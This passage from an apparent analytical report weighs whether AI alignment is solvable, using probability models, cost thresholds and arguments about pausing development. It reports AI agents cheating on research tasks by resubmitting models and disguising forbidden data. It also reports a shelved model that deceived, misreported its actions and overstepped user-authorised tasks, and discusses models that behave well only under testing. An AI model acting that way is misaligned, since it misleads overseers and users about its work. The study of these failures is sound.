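The study is at most a milestone toward aligning superhuman systems, and perhaps not an informative one. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose results this good had a 90% chance of appearing by now if superhuman alignment is solvable and an 80% chance if it isn't. Seeing such results would then lower the chance that it is unsolvable from 31% to 29%.

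A second experiment is closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and more informative than training small models, because a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were close in ability, people understood the ten problems in advance, and the score came from the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve.

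Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they disguised forbidden training data. None of the 39 became a reported result, and the agents mostly revealed their intentions in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to score well could manipulate the tests or choose only its best runs.

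### A model that OpenAI didn't release

A month later, OpenAI got what looks like the opposite result. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 because the model fell short in internal tests. It behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised.

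OpenAI's methods failed to meet its standard for a current model, but this is almost no evidence that the standard is unreachable. Even if OpenAI put 100 researcher-years into aligning this one model, adding them to the field's 4,000 would raise the probability that the problem is unsolvable by about 0.05 percentage points.

The reason for the failure may be more informative. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", in which a system stops before it has finished a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep a model within its limits and still have it push through obstacles. If these two goals always conflicted, no amount of training would fully achieve both, and q would be high for a standard that requires both. But a single regression can't establish that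 they always conflict. GPT-6.1's predecessor had done better on honesty and scope, and OpenAI plans to find out what went wrong and keep improving the underlying model.

The case also shows that the most modest version of alignment doesn't stay solved. A method that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor, so developers face a new threshold with each generation. If the thresholds rise faster than cumulative effort, the field could succeed for years and then fall behind, even though no single threshold was impossible to meet. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that the hardest failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days, which would make safety experiments slower than work on capabilities.

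The decision was a success in one respect, because OpenAI acted on a warning from its tests. Bowkis and colleagues fear the opposite case, in which a test wrongly reassures developers. OpenAI's response shows that developers can recognise some failures in current models, but they might still miss a false solution for a system clever enough to behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

### Does a higher q make research pointless?

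Alignment research can be a good investment even if one strongly doubts that alignment is solvable. After 4,000 failed researcher-years, with q at 20%, another researcher-year has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of solving the problem. At $300,000 per researcher-year, it is worth paying for if a solution is worth more than $18 billion. With q at 80%, the threshold is about $100 billion. Both thresholds are small compared with what people on every side of the debate believe is at stake. These figures ignore the possibility that someone else would have found the solution in time.

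A subtler objection concerns beliefs that pile up at the two extremes. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) asks how much a fixed amount of effort can change the chance p of a good outcome, if the effort shifts the odds by the same factor whatever they are. The change in p is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and tiny near 0 or 1. When p itself is uncertain, the average of p(1 − p) is

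p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p,

where p̄ is the average value of p. So the more someone's beliefs are divided between "almost hopeless" and "almost guaranteed", the less she should expect her effort to achieve.

Suppose two funders both think there is a 50% chance that advanced AI turns out well. One thinks it really is a toss-up. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be so hard that the chance is 2% or so easy that it is 98%. By this formula, the second should expect the same work to achieve about a thirteenth as much. Forethought applied the formula to the chance that a surviving civilisation flourishes, and concluded that such uncertainty reduced the expected effect of effort by about 60%. It guessed that the reduction was smaller for the chance of survival, because people know more about that.

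The formula only partly suits alignment because it assumes that a given effort shifts the odds equally everywhere. In the threshold model, an extra researcher-year does nothing until total effort reaches D. But both lead to the same advice, to ask how much probability lies in the middle. In 2023, Anthropic gave a similar reason for aiming its research at the intermediate scenarios, where it expected safety work to make the most difference.

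### The case for studying limits

A higher q strengthens the case for investigating whether the problem has a solution. In pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic plans to gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and to "sound the alarm" so that institutions can stop dangerous development. If its own attempts at alignment fail, Anthropic expects that to be a key sign that the problem is insoluble.

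Judging by the model, this sign will be faint. If total effort grew tenfold without success, the chance of unsolvability would rise from 31% to only 37%, while an apparent obstacle as strong as the one in Ann's example would raise it to 82%. Few people would accept a permanent ban on a valuable technology because researchers hadn't yet made it safe, but they might if researchers could state what makes safety impossible and show it happening in an experiment.

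Supporters of this work add that it may be much easier than alignment itself. Some of the failures people fear, such as a system that behaves well only during training, might appear in small models that are safe to study. An experiment designed to produce them could test whether the optimists or the pessimists are right, long before anyone builds a superhuman system. Steady progress on easy problems can't test this, because both sides expect it.

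The main objection is that results about limits rarely match the question developers face. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as an exchange of messages between people and AI agents until their estimates agree. He proves that they can agree with high probability, but that the number of messages can become impractically large as tasks become more complex. He also identifies conditions under which alignment is more feasible. In this report's model, his result shifts belief from "impossible" to "possible but impractical in general", and developers can reply that they need only the more feasible cases. They might reply the same way to a stronger theorem, since engineers often respond to an impossibility proof by changing the goal.

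If researchers looked for an obstacle and found none, the result would also be hard to interpret. Developers might take it as permission to continue, even if the search had been small.

### The case for delay

A higher q weakens one argument for delaying advanced AI and strengthens another. The first is that delay gives researchers time to find a solution. In the table above, a ten-year delay gives them a 17% chance of finding one if q is 5%, but only a 2% chance if q is 80%. The second is that nobody should build a system that nobody can make safe. Someone with a moderate q might therefore want a pause, while someone with a very high q would want developers to give up on building advanced AI.

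Anthropic made this distinction in 2023. It said that the right response to a "near-pessimistic" scenario might be to halt AI progress while the world concentrates on safety research, and that the response to a fully pessimistic one is to not develop very advanced AI. MIRI researchers argue for an international halt without claiming that q is high, because a solution that arrives after the deadline is no better than none. Support for some kind of slowdown has spread to AI companies. Rai reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures.

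Opponents of delay reply that it could stop the research it is meant to help. Anthropic argued that many of the most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, ten years of work on weaker systems would produce less progress than assumed in the table. A company that stopped alone might also let less careful competitors take the lead. And if q is low and the difficulty modest, delay postpones large benefits when researchers would have solved the problem in time anyway.

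Critics of Anthropic's approach answer that this reasoning assumes the hopeful scenarios. Building more powerful systems to study them makes sense if the dangers appear gradually and researchers can correct them, but it is itself dangerous if alignment is close to impossible or deception appears suddenly. Anthropic conceded that the signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, and said developers should assume they could be in one until they have enough evidence that they aren't.

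The amount of evidence needed also depends on q. In the earlier example, reviewers accepted one in ten false solutions, and an accepted solution had an 83% chance of being real when q was 20% but only a 37% chance when q was 80%. Suppose developers must decide whether to end a pause after reviewers accept a solution. At the lower q, going ahead is worth the risk if the harm from a disaster would be less than five times the benefit of a safe system. At the higher q, the harm would have to be less than about 60% of the benefit. Someone who expects the worst outcome to be human extinction would refuse in both cases and ask for a review that accepts far fewer false solutions.
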